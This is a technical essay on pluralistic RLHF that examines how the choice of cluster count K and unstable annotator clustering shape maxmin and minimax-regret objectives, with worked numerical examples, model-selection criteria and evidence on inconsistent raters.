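The maxmin objective maximizes the lowest cluster reward, and a cluster's reward is roughly the average of its members' rewards. The objective therefore doesn't account for differences within a cluster. A larger $K$ turns more of these into differences between clusters, so the objective responds more to people whom the policy serves badly. In effect, $K$ sets the degree of inequality aversion, like the exponent $p$ of a power mean, although developers usually choose $K$ for other reasons.

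### From the average to the worst-off person

Suppose that all annotators' rewards have the same zero and scale, which real reward models don't guarantee, and that each cluster's reward is exactly the mean of its members' rewards. If cluster $C_k$ has $n_k$ members and $r_i(\pi)$ is annotator $i$'s expected reward under policy $\pi$, then

$$R_k(\pi) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in C_k} r_i(\pi)$$

With $K=1$, the only cluster reward is the mean over all annotators, so the maxmin objective is the average rule. With one cluster per annotator, the objective is the reward of the worst-off individual, which is the egalitarian rule that Chakraborty and colleagues started from.

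Between these ends, splitting a cluster never raises the objective. Under any policy, the mean of the whole cluster is a weighted average of the means of its two parts, so at least one part has a mean no higher than the whole. Under minimax regret, splitting never lowers the largest regret. No single policy can give a cluster more than its parts would get from their own best policies, so the cluster's regret is at most the weighted average of the parts' regrets.

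With an intermediate $K$, a small transfer from a better-off person to the worst-off person can also lower the objective, which cannot happen at either extreme. Suppose one cluster has two people with rewards 0 and 10, and another has two people with rewards of 3 each. The cluster means are 5 and 3, so the objective is 3. If a person with 3 gives 1 to the person with 0, the means become 5.5 and 2.5, and the objective falls to 2.5. The average rule ($K=1$) is indifferent to this transfer, and the individual minimum ($K=4$) rises from 0 to 1. The maxmin rule over clusters can therefore violate the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people and is one of the axioms behind the exponential family of rules that Park and colleagues use.

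### Three types of annotator

Suppose there are three types of annotator, A, B and C, and three possible responses to a prompt.

| Type | Share of annotators | Response x | Response y | Response z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The policy must choose one response, and we ignore the KL penalty. The next table shows each response's lowest cluster reward for every possible clustering of the types. The last two columns show the maxmin and minimax regret choices.

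| Clusters | x | y | z | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K=1$: everyone together | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 | x | x |
| $K=2$: A with C, B alone | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.50 | y | y |
| $K=2$: B with C, A alone | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.50 | y | x |
| $K=2$: A with B, C alone | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | z | z |
| $K=3$: each type alone | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | z | y |

Under the maxmin rule, type C gets 0 with one cluster, 0.1 or 0.5 with two, and 0.5 with three. With two clusters, C gets 0.5 only if it has its own cluster. When C shares a cluster with A, it makes up a seventh of that cluster, so the cluster's reward for response y is 0.53 even though C's own reward is 0.1. Averaging within any mixed cluster hides minorities in the same way as averaging in a pooled reward model.

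If the policy can randomise between responses, optimising for a cluster that combines A and C can even lower C's reward. The best policy then gives x about 24% of the time and y about 76%, which raises the lowest cluster reward from 0.53 to 0.61 but lowers C's reward from 0.10 to 0.08.

Minimax regret is even more sensitive to the clustering. With two clusters, it picks a different response for each of the three ways of grouping the types. When each type has its own cluster, it picks y rather than z, because z would give type A a regret of 0.5, while y gives A and C a regret of 0.4 each. A developer who adopts minimax regret to avoid depending on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards still has to get the clusters right.

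The example also shows how $K$ corresponds to the exponent $p$ of a power mean. If we weight the three types by their shares, the power mean picks x when $p$ is above about 0.42, y when $p$ is between 0.42 and −0.28, and z below that. The maxmin rule moves through the same choices in the same order as $K$ rises from 1 to 3, provided the two-cluster solution groups C with A or B. But a developer who sets $p$ has to decide openly how much weight to give badly served people.

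We can work out which two-cluster solution a fitting procedure would choose. For small reward gaps, the loss of fit from merging two types is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1+w_2}\,\|g_1-g_2\|^2$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the types' shares and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the lists of their reward gaps for the three pairs of responses. If annotators compare every pair equally often, merging B with C costs 0.04, merging A with C costs 0.13 and merging A with B costs 0.23. A and C differ more than A and B do, but merging them costs little more than half as much because C is so small. The best fit with $K=2$ therefore merges B with C. This gives y under the maxmin rule and x under minimax regret, so C gets 0.1 or nothing.

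### When a larger K protects people less

The splitting argument assumes that the clusters at $K+1$ come from dividing a cluster at $K$. But fitting procedures usually start again for each $K$, and the new clusters can cut across the old ones. Suppose six groups of equal size are spread evenly along a political scale, and the current policy gives them these rewards:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
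|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

K-means clusters neighbouring groups together because their positions on the scale vary much more than anything else about them. With $K=2$, it puts groups 1 to 3 in one cluster and groups 4 to 6 in the other, with average rewards of 0.70 and 0.33. With $K=3$, it forms three pairs of neighbours, with averages of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. The lowest cluster reward rises from 0.33 to 0.45, although the policy and everyone's rewards are unchanged. Group 4, the worst off, is in the lowest cluster when $K=2$, but when $K=3$ it shares a cluster with group 3, the best off, and the rule prioritizes only groups 5 and 6.

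A developer can prevent this by fitting the clusters hierarchically, so that each new cluster comes from splitting an old one. Each solution then fits the data somewhat worse than the best solution for that $K$. The guarantee covers only the objective's value at a given policy, and the policy changes with the clusters, so a particular person can still end up worse off after a split.

The other assumption is that a cluster's reward is the mean of its members' rewards. A fitted reward model averages choice probabilities instead, which compresses strong preferences. The difference is tiny in the example with three types. If B and C share a cluster, their mean reward gap between x and y is 0.325 in favour of y, and the fitted gap is 0.324. But if all the rewards were ten times larger, the mean gap would be 3.25 and the fitted gap only about 2.4. So even $K=1$ only approximates the average rule.

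### How developers choose K

*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) gives a typical reason for clustering. One reward model for everyone fits badly and one for each user is impractical, so a small number of clusters is a compromise. Fairness is not part of this reasoning. The method learns a map from users to $K$ clusters, with $K$ fixed beforehand. The map is meant to reveal the best number of clusters, but at most it can leave some of the $K$ clusters empty.

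The most direct way to choose $K$ is by held-out likelihood. The developer sets aside some of each annotator's choices, fits the clusters to the rest for several values of $K$, and keeps the value that gives the held-out choices the highest average log-probability. A new cluster improves predictions for its members but adds parameters that the developer has to estimate from the same data.

Suppose a group makes a share $s$ of the $N$ comparisons, and that its choices lose $D$ in log-probability per comparison when a larger cluster absorbs it. Each cluster's model has $q$ parameters. By a standard approximation, estimation error costs about $q/(2N)$ per held-out comparison for each extra cluster. A separate cluster therefore improves the held-out likelihood only if

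$$s\,D > \frac{q}{2N}$$

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is an alternative that doesn't need held-out data. The developer chooses the $K$ with the lowest value of $-2\log L + Q\log N$, where $L$ is the likelihood of the training choices and $Q$ is the total number of parameters. The approximate condition for a separate cluster is then stricter by a factor of $\log N$:

$$s\,D > \frac{q\log N}{2N}$$

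Suppose a developer has 50,000 comparisons and fits 100 parameters per cluster, and that $D=0.1$ for some group. This means the group picks one of two responses 72% of the time when the larger cluster's model predicts 50%. By held-out likelihood, the group would get its own cluster if it made more than 1% of the comparisons, but under BIC it would need about 11%. For a group with a 3% share to get its own cluster under BIC, $D$ would have to be 3.6 times as large. Both thresholds are optimistic because they assume that the developer knows who belongs to the group.

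BIC also can't be used to choose the number of clusters for large reward models. A second cluster can improve the log-likelihood on $N$ comparisons by at most $N\log 2$, because a pooled model that gives every response the same score predicts each choice with probability one half. With 50,000 comparisons, BIC's penalty exceeds this limit once each cluster has more than about 6,400 parameters. A developer who fine-tunes a language model for each cluster and counts all its parameters would always choose $K=1$.

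Held-out likelihood works better, but the improvement from a small cluster is easy to miss. If accuracy on a 3% group's choices rises from 50% to 72%, overall accuracy rises by 0.66 percentage points, which is about the sampling error of an accuracy score measured on 5,000 choices.

Developers who represent annotators as points and cluster them often use the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, $K$. For each annotator, let $a$ be the average distance to the others in the same cluster, and $b$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The annotator's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the developer picks the $K$ with the highest average score. Because $b$ requires a second cluster, the score can't show that there is only one.

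*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* shows that choosing $K$ by silhouette score can group very different annotators together. The study clustered annotators who had labelled texts as sexist or not, trying every $K$ from 2 to 20 separately for English and Spanish. For English, the score was highest at $K=3$, with clusters of 75, 224 and 49 annotators who labelled an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of texts as sexist. For Spanish, it was highest at $K=2$, but one cluster contained annotators whose rates ranged from 7% to 89%. The researchers used three clusters instead, which reduced the average distance between an annotator's rate and their cluster's mean from 0.099 to 0.059 and kept at least 17% of the annotators in every cluster. Four clusters scored no better than three, and two of them had almost the same average rate.

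I think the researchers were reasonable to overrule the score, but it means their judgement settled the number of clusters. If they had followed the score and then trained a policy with a maxmin rule, one average would have represented both someone who rarely sees sexism and someone who sees it almost everywhere.

In some studies, $K$ depends on how the data was collected. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree on tasks such as labelling hate speech. It sets $K$ to the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one item, with the aim of having every item represented. If the same three people label every item, each becomes a separate cluster, and a maxmin rule would protect the worst-off individual. The same rule would protect the worst-off of three broad clusters if 300 people took turns and each item got three labels. Paying for a fourth label on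 every item would add a cluster and make the rule more egalitarian, although nobody's preferences would have changed.

A nonparametric prior avoids fixing $K$ in advance. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) uses one, the Pitman-Yor prior, to group assessors with similar preferences, and gives a sound dataset with 46 assessors as a case where this could be useful. The prior assigns a probability to every way of dividing people into clusters. One can picture people joining one at a time. If $n$ people have already joined and formed $G$ clusters, the next person does one of the following:

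- joins an existing cluster with $n_g$ members with probability $(n_g - a)/(n+\theta)$
- starts a new cluster with probability $(\theta + aG)/(n+\theta)$

Here $a$ is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1, and $\theta$ controls how readily new clusters form. The fitting procedure combines these probabilities with people's rankings, but the developer still influences $K$ by choosing $a$ and $\theta$. For 46 people and $a=0$, the expected number of clusters under the prior alone is about 3 if $\theta$ is 0.5, 4 if it is 1, and 12 if it is 5. The prior also makes a person more likely to join a large cluster than a small one, which shifts people with ambiguous records towards the majority, as the mixture weights do in soft EM.

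The same bias appears in methods that don't use clusters of annotators. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) fit a small set of weighted reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They measure the mismatch by the average squared difference. If the set leaves out a group with share $s$ and represents everyone else perfectly, the difference is at most $s$, so the squared error is at most $s^2$. Leaving out a 10% group therefore produces an error of at most 0.01.

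Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. The aim is to exclude extreme views that most people would strongly reject, but this can also exclude a harmless minority. If 10% of annotators have tastes exactly opposite to everyone else's, the majority's reward function disagrees with a random annotator 10% of the time and the minority's does so 90% of the time. If a developer starts with a perfectly calibrated set and removes any function that disagrees more than five times as often as the best one, the cutoff is 50% and the minority's function is removed.

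Average fit, average silhouette and average calibration all give each group a weight at most proportional to its size. When a developer uses one of them to choose $K$, the majority largely determines whether a minority gets a cluster for the maxmin rule to protect. One remedy would be to check how well the model with each value of $K$ predicts the annotators whom the current model predicts worst. But some of those people are inconsistent, so the developer would need repeated answers to the same questions to tell them apart from people with unusual tastes.

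### What a large K costs

If every criterion for choosing $K$ tends to leave out small groups, a developer might set $K$ high instead, but this leaves each cluster with less data, and the maxmin rule relies on the reward models of the clusters with the least data.

Park and colleagues give an error bound for their method, in which clusters share fixed features. Let $d$ be the number of features and $N_p$ the number of comparisons each annotator makes. Then, leaving out constants and terms that don't depend on the clusters, the average loss per annotator compared with a policy tailored to that person is at most of the order of

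$$\left(\frac{\log(2K/\delta) + dK\log(N_p/d)}{N_p} + \Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{disc}_i\Big)^2\right)^{1/4}$$

where $N$ is the number of annotators and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The discrepancy $\mathrm{disc}_i$ measures how differently any reward function could fit annotator $i$'s choices and the pooled choices of their cluster. More clusters raise the fraction on the left, because there are more weights to estimate, and lower the discrepancies, because each cluster is more uniform. Park and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variance and bias.

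The bound grows slowly with $K$. If the left-hand term dominates, going from 2 clusters to 32 doubles it. The bound doesn't shrink when more annotators join, although one would expect it to if each cluster's reward became more accurate with more members. Park and colleagues explain that their proof has to cover every possible assignment of annotators to clusters, which makes the rate slower. The bound also has no meaning when annotators make fewer comparisons than there are features, because $\log(N_p/d)$ is then negative. This would often be the case for participants in the PRISM dataset, who had about five conversations each.

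More importantly for a worst-off rule, the bound covers the average annotator. A value of $K$ that minimises it could still leave a small cluster with a very inaccurate reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* uses a bound for each group separately. If group $u$ makes $N_u$ comparisons, the error in its reward weights shrinks like

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N_u}}$$

in the directions that its comparisons cover. A group with 10% of the data therefore has about three times the error of a group with 90%.

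The same researchers repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment while varying the minority's share of the data. As the share fell, MaxMin-RLHF's reviews scored worse for the minority, well below those of a policy trained with the true rewards. The minority came close to parity with the majority only when it had about 20% of the data. The theory assumes that the developer knows who belongs to each group, so the loss of accuracy doesn't depend on clustering mistakes. With six or more clusters, at least one must have less than 20% of the data. But 20% isn't a universal threshold, because accuracy depends on the number of comparisons, and a group with 5% of a large dataset may have plenty.

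With a larger $K$, the rule is also more likely to respond to errors in the reward models. Suppose all $K$ clusters have the same true reward, and our estimates of it have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the lowest estimate is $0.56\sigma$ too low with 2 clusters, $1.03\sigma$ with 4 and $1.54\sigma$ with 10. The standard deviation $\sigma$ also grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, because each cluster gets less data. The objective then increasingly favors whichever cluster's reward model happens to underestimate the policy's reward, even though that cluster may not be badly served.

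Large values of $K$ also require richer data. $K$ clusters can't always be identified from rankings of $2K-1$ or fewer responses, and the proof by Li and colleagues that longer rankings solve this problem requires at least $K$ generated responses per prompt. Training can also take longer with more clusters. Chidambaram and colleagues report that a DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight graphics processors. If each run trains one cluster's policy, their five EM iterations take about five hours for four clusters, and trying every $K$ from 1 to 8 takes about 45 hours.

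### The values of K in published experiments

In published experiments, $K$ has been small, and the researchers often knew how many groups there were because they had built them.

| Study | $K$ | Groups built into the data | How $K$ was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 2 | 2 | Matched to the simulated groups |
| Park and colleagues | 2 | None; five real workers | Fixed at 2 |
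| Chidambaram and colleagues, survey data | 4 | 4 countries | Validation data from each country |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, personality data | 4 | 3 personalities | Validation data from each personality |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, k-means baseline | 2 | 4 countries or 3 personalities | Fixed at 2 |
| Li and colleagues, synthetic rankings | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | Matched to the simulated groups |
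| *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* | 3 | None; real annotators | Silhouette score for English, judgement for Spanish |

An experiment that sets $K$ to the true number of groups can test the rest of the procedure, but not what happens when the developer chooses the wrong $K$. Chidambaram and colleagues come closest to testing this. They tried several values of $K$ and measured accuracy and reward margins on validation data from each true group. Accuracy showed no trend as $K$ changed. For every group in both datasets, the reward margin either peaked at four clusters or rose only slightly after that, so they chose four regardless of the mix of groups in the validation data.

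Checking each group separately is useful because an average can hide a small group's results. But it requires group labels, which a developer who needs to infer clusters doesn't have. The reward margin also favours a large $K$, since each group is scored on its best policy. Deciding when increasing $K$ adds too little to the margin to matter is a matter of judgement.

For the personality data, this method chose four clusters for three personalities, so the table of regrets in the previous section has four columns for that dataset. If EM had recovered the personalities perfectly, the fourth cluster would have had to split one of them. Such a split is harmless in theory because the two halves of a uniform group have the same mean reward. With limited data, however, their fitted rewards differ by chance, and the regret rule treats the difference as real. But EM-DPO had low accuracy on these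 data, so it is more likely that some clusters mixed personalities.

No published study seems to vary $K$ and then measure how the true worst-off group fares under the final policy, although a small or recent one could easily exist. Chidambaram and colleagues scored their sets of policies before aggregating them, so their tuning results don't show how $K$ affects a single deployed model. Their simulated data could be used to test this directly, by running the whole procedure for each $K$ from 1 to 8, with several random starts, and recording each country's or personality's reward under the aggregated policy. I expect the smallest group to do better as $K$ rises, until its cluster has too little data to fit a good reward model, but we can't tell from the arithmetic above where that point lies for real language models.

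## What happens when cluster assignments are unstable

Even with the right $K$, the same procedure can group annotators differently on a second run. Regrouping doesn't affect the average reward over all annotators, because each person's reward counts the same in any cluster. But the maxmin rule uses only the lowest cluster mean, so moving a few annotators can change who benefits from it.

### Why assignments change

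EM improves the fit at every step, but it can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, proved that this can happen even with unlimited data and only three equally large, well-separated groups. In their example, two groups lie close together and the third lies far away, and EM can settle with one centre between the two neighbours and two centres on the distant group. As the number of groups grows, the probability of a bad result from random starting points approaches 1 exponentially fast.

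The proofs concern points drawn from normal distributions, but preference clusters could fail in the same way. Two minorities with somewhat similar tastes would share one reward model, while the majority would get two nearly identical ones. The maxmin rule would then include the two minorities only as an average.

A good random start is less likely when groups differ in size. Suppose a majority has 80% of the annotators and two minorities have 10% each, and the developer starts each of three clusters from the choices of a randomly drawn annotator. The three annotators come from three different groups 4.8% of the time, and they all come from the majority 51% of the time. EM can recover from some poor starts, so these figures aren't failure rates.

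Two clusters are an easier case. *On the Behavior of the Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Mixture Models* (2018) proves that EM converges to the true parameters from a random start for one family of mixtures with two equally weighted components. Chakraborty and colleagues' perfect recovery of two equal groups is therefore little evidence about larger $K$. For mixtures of ranking models, *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) notes that EM converges to the true parameters if it starts close enough to them and the signal is strong.

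Chidambaram and colleagues choose the starting point with k-means. They warn that EM may also stop at a saddle point, where the fit is level but not at a peak. *The Sign Estimator* starts every cluster at a random point near the pooled fit, which usually lies closest to the majority's preferences.

A good starting point doesn't help much if each annotator has made only a few choices. Suppose every comparison sets a brief answer against a detailed one, and annotators pick the brief answer with probability 0.7 if they belong to the majority and 0.3 if they belong to the minority. The developer knows both models and puts each annotator in the cluster that better predicts their choices, without weighting by cluster size, which means sorting annotators by the kind of answer they picked more often. The table assumes that the minority makes up 10% of annotators.

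| Comparisons per annotator | Annotators in the wrong cluster | Size of the "minority" cluster | Share of that cluster who belong to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 21% |
| 5 | 16% | 23% | 36% |
| 9 | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 15 | 5% | 14% | 68% |

After five comparisons, 84% of annotators are in the right cluster, but the majority is nine times as large as the minority, so its misplaced members outnumber the minority's correctly placed ones. Only 36% of the annotators in the minority cluster belong to the minority. A worst-off rule that served this cluster would mostly protect misplaced members of the majority.

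The error is hard to detect from the data used for clustering. The procedure assigned annotators to the "minority" cluster if they picked at least three detailed answers out of five, and together they picked the detailed answer 69% of the time, close to the minority's true rate of 70%. If the developer refits the models and reassigns everyone, nobody changes clusters, and hard EM stops. But if the same people made new comparisons, they would pick the detailed answer only 45% of the time. The cluster's reward model would seem to match the minority's preference on length, but what it learned about tastes that didn't affect the sorting, such as tone, would come mostly from misassigned majority members.

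Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, avoid reusing choices in this way by splitting the comparisons into two samples, clustering users on one and fitting each cluster's Bradley-Terry model on the other. They also cluster on a less noisy summary of each user's choices, which is each response's wins minus its losses. This works when many users compare the same responses, but a typical language-model dataset has new responses for every prompt.

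In their theorem, when there are about as many responses as users, the number of comparisons each user must make grows with the square of the number of types, ignoring logarithmic factors. The constants are far too large for this to be a practical target. With 1,000 users, 1,000 responses and two types, the theorem requires about 337,000 comparisons per user and still allows up to 14% of a cluster to be misplaced.

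Wu and colleagues also prove that a cluster's fitted scores stay close to the true scores when a few of its members are misplaced. This is reassuring for large clusters, but a small cluster can receive more wrong members than right ones even when the overall error rate is low, as in the table.

A different sample of prompts can also move annotators between clusters. With five new comparisons each, 27% of the annotators in the example would change clusters, although their tastes had not changed. A different sample of annotators changes the data that each cluster's model learns from. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much labels depend on the annotator. Every pair of language models used as annotators disagreed on 10–20% of the safety labels in the BeaverTails dataset. The paper suggests that different human annotators would change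 at least as many labels, but doesn't test this.

Some people belong to different clusters on different topics. Suppose an annotator chooses like the majority on politics and like the minority on health, with the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. They land in the majority cluster 85% of the time if 12 of their 15 comparisons are about politics, but only 15% of the time if 12 are about health. More comparisons would make the assignment depend more reliably on the mix of topics, but wouldn't settle where this person belongs.

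There is some evidence that real judgements vary in this way. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of a person's traits depended on the kind of harm. Political affiliation, for example, changed how much weight people gave to harm to children. These interactions were statistically significant but small.

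The developer's technical choices, such as the length of the vector representing each annotator, can also change which annotators look most alike. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* learned a vector for each of 21 people who had compared text summaries, once with 8 numbers per person and once with 16. The two most similar pairs it lists are workers 8 and 9 and workers 1 and 4 for the shorter vectors, but workers 3 and 5 and workers 5 and 15 for the longer ones.

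The similarities are also about as high as chance would produce. The highest for the short vectors is 0.80, and 21 random vectors of that length, which form 210 pairs, should produce about one pair at least that similar. The highest listed for the long vectors is 0.45, which about seven random pairs should reach. Clusters built on these vectors may therefore reflect little more than the random initialization.

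### Measuring stability

The usual measure of agreement between two clusterings is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which checks whether pairs of people who share a cluster in one also share a cluster in the other. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of people in cluster $i$ of the first clustering and cluster $j$ of the second, and let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the cluster sizes. Define

$$T=\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2},\qquad A=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2},\qquad B=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2},\qquad E=\frac{AB}{\binom n2}$$

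$T$ counts the pairs that share a cluster in both clusterings, and $E$ is the number one would expect by chance. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{T-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E}$$

An ARI of 1 means the clusterings are identical, and an ARI of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. Because the index compares pairs of items, it doesn't change if cluster 1 in one run is numbered cluster 3 in the next.

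The simplest check for instability is to repeat the clustering with different random starts. *Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a study of how visitors move around theme parks, compares its main clustering with 300 others from random starts. *One note in three* (2026) reports an unstable result from grouping 618 findings about AI note-taking systems with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. Changing only the random seed gave 17, 20 or 21 clusters, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between pairs of runs ranged from 0.67 to 0.81.

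Agreement across starts measures only how much the algorithm's randomness matters, because the data stay the same. A bootstrap instead draws new samples of annotators at random with replacement and clusters each one. The theme park study uses a variant with 1,000 random subsets, each containing 80% of the visitors. For each pair of visitors, it records how often they shared a cluster among the runs that included both.

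A high score in these tests doesn't mean that the clusters are distinct, because an algorithm can divide a continuous spread of people in the same place every time. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026), a study of online learners, reports a mean bootstrap ARI of 0.98 for its five clusters. Assignments also stayed stable when the study split the largest cluster into four styles, although the silhouette score for that split was only about 0.2.

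A high score also doesn't mean that the annotators are in the right clusters. In the example with brief and detailed answers, resampling a large number of annotators would give an ARI close to 1, because each person's five choices stay the same and the fitted models hardly change. Almost everyone returns to the same cluster, right or wrong. Clustering each annotator twice, on separate sets of choices, reveals the problem. With two sets of five, 73% of annotators stay in the same cluster, but 65% would do so by chance with clusters of these sizes, and the ARI is only 0.13.

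The ARI is also a poor fit for a worst-off rule because large clusters contain most of the pairs, so the smallest cluster barely affects it. Suppose 1,000 annotators form clusters of 600, 350 and 50. In a second run, the cluster of 350 absorbs the 50, and another 50 people split off from the largest cluster to form the third. The ARI is 0.82, even though everyone from the original smallest cluster is now in a cluster of 400.

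Developers should therefore report the overlap for each cluster separately, dividing the number of people in both versions of the cluster by the number in at least one. The overlap is 0 for the smallest cluster in the last example and 0.26 for the "minority" cluster in the test with two sets of choices. Developers can also measure stability for each annotator. *Assigning Confidence* (2026) matches the clusters of two runs so that as many points as possible stay together. After matching many runs, it scores each point by the share of pairs of runs that put it in matched clusters.

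### What a minimum does with noisy clusters

Taking the minimum reward across clusters can turn a small change in assignments into a large change in policy. Suppose cluster P has 10 members, cluster Q has 20, and the policy must choose between responses x and y. One member of P has a reward of 0.90 for x and 0.50 for y. A second clustering run moves this person to Q.

| | Response x | Response y | Maxmin picks |
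|---|---|---|---|
| P, first run | 0.50 | 0.62 | |
| Q, first run | 0.60 | 0.48 | |
| Lowest, first run | 0.50 | 0.48 | x |
| P, second run | 0.46 | 0.63 | |
| Q, second run | 0.61 | 0.48 | |
| Lowest, second run | 0.46 | 0.48 | y |

Moving one person out of 30 changes the chosen response, which lowers Q's average reward from 0.61 to 0.48. The reward of the person who moved also drops, from 0.90 to 0.50. The average reward over all 30 people is 0.57 for x and 0.53 for y in both runs, so the average rule would pick x in both.

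If the policy can mix responses, the change is smaller. The best mix gives x 58% of the time in the first run and 49% in the second. With a KL penalty, the best policy changes continuously with the rewards, and it can change faster when the penalty is weaker.

Taking the minimum also tends to pick a cluster whose reward is underestimated, so a larger $K$ makes the rule more likely to respond to noise. If five clusters are equally well off and their reward estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest estimate is on average 0.23 below the truth. The rule then gives up some of the other clusters' reward to help a cluster that isn't badly served.

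Estimates for small clusters have larger errors, so the rule, which picks the cluster with the lowest estimate, picks small clusters too often. If five clusters are equally well off, but the standard error is 0.1 for four of them and 0.4 for a small fifth cluster, the small cluster has the lowest estimate about 40% of the time. The rule can also miss a small cluster that is badly served if its estimate happens to be too high.

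Sampling errors average out over many training rounds, but errors in the reward models remain because the same models score every batch. A developer can pick the cluster with the lowest reward using reward models fitted to one half of the data, then measure its reward with models fitted to the other half. This removes most of the bias from the reported figure, but it doesn't show whether the chosen cluster really has the lowest reward.

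### Careless annotators as the worst-off cluster

Annotators who click at random can end up in a cluster of their own. Suppose a careless annotator compares ten pairs of responses, and a cluster's reward model gives one response in each pair a 90% chance of being chosen. If the annotator picks that response five times, the model assigns the ten choices a probability of $0.9^5\times0.1^5$. A model that gives every response the same score assigns them $0.5^{10}$, which is 165 times higher. If one of the $K$ reward models is nearly flat, careless annotators will therefore tend to be assigned to it, and refitting it on their choices keeps it flat.

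Under some versions of the worst-off rule, a cluster of careless annotators can block improvements that everyone else wants. Suppose all attentive annotators pick response a over response b 90% of the time, and the careless cluster happens to pick b 52% of the time. The starting model gives each response half the time, and the developer measures each cluster's reward as its gain over the starting model. Moving the policy towards a slightly lowers the careless cluster's reward, so the rule keeps the policy at 50:50, as it does for any clusters with opposite preferences.

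Minimax regret nearly avoids the problem. The careless cluster's reward gap between the responses is only 0.08, compared with 2.2 for the others, so its regret is always small. The policy that minimises the largest regret gives response *a* 96% of the time. Maximising the lowest raw reward would instead train the policy only on the careless cluster's noise if the arbitrary constant in its rewards put its scores below everyone else's.

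A developer can instead give each annotator $i$ a consistency parameter $c_i$, so that the probability of choosing $y_1$ becomes $\sigma\big(c_i\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistical problems, describes such a parameter, which is larger for people whose choices follow the reward more closely. Careless annotators then get a $c_i$ near zero and don't need their own cluster. But a careful annotator with only mild preferences also gets a low $c_i$.

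### Evidence on inconsistent raters and filtering

Inconsistent answers are common in real preference data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice in PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. This applied to 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms. (A robustness check on a much larger set of PRISM pairs gives 55%, so the PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs one counts.)

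One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone rated identical exchanges inconsistently, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. Even a careful annotator could rate a greeting at random, so these inconsistencies don't show that someone was careless.

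Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what happens when a developer filters out inconsistent raters. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as they do in general, which they interpret as weak or absent preferences.

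The abstract reports that filtering out high-inconsistency raters reverses the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix gives a smaller effect for that filter. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts, and it is unclear from the appendix whether any of these were among the 17. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 of 150.

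Even the 11% may overstate the effect of inconsistency. About two thirds of the prompts in PluriHarms were meant to be borderline, and with five raters, a borderline verdict can change by chance. The fair comparison would be with a randomly chosen half of the raters, but the appendix doesn't include it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether filtering improves the reward model is still an open question.

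They also found that consistent and inconsistent raters disagreed about harm, which matters more for clustering. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their mean harm rating was −0.65. A developer who removed the less consistent half would therefore mostly remove lenient raters. If those raters had formed a cluster, the maxmin rule could no longer protect them.

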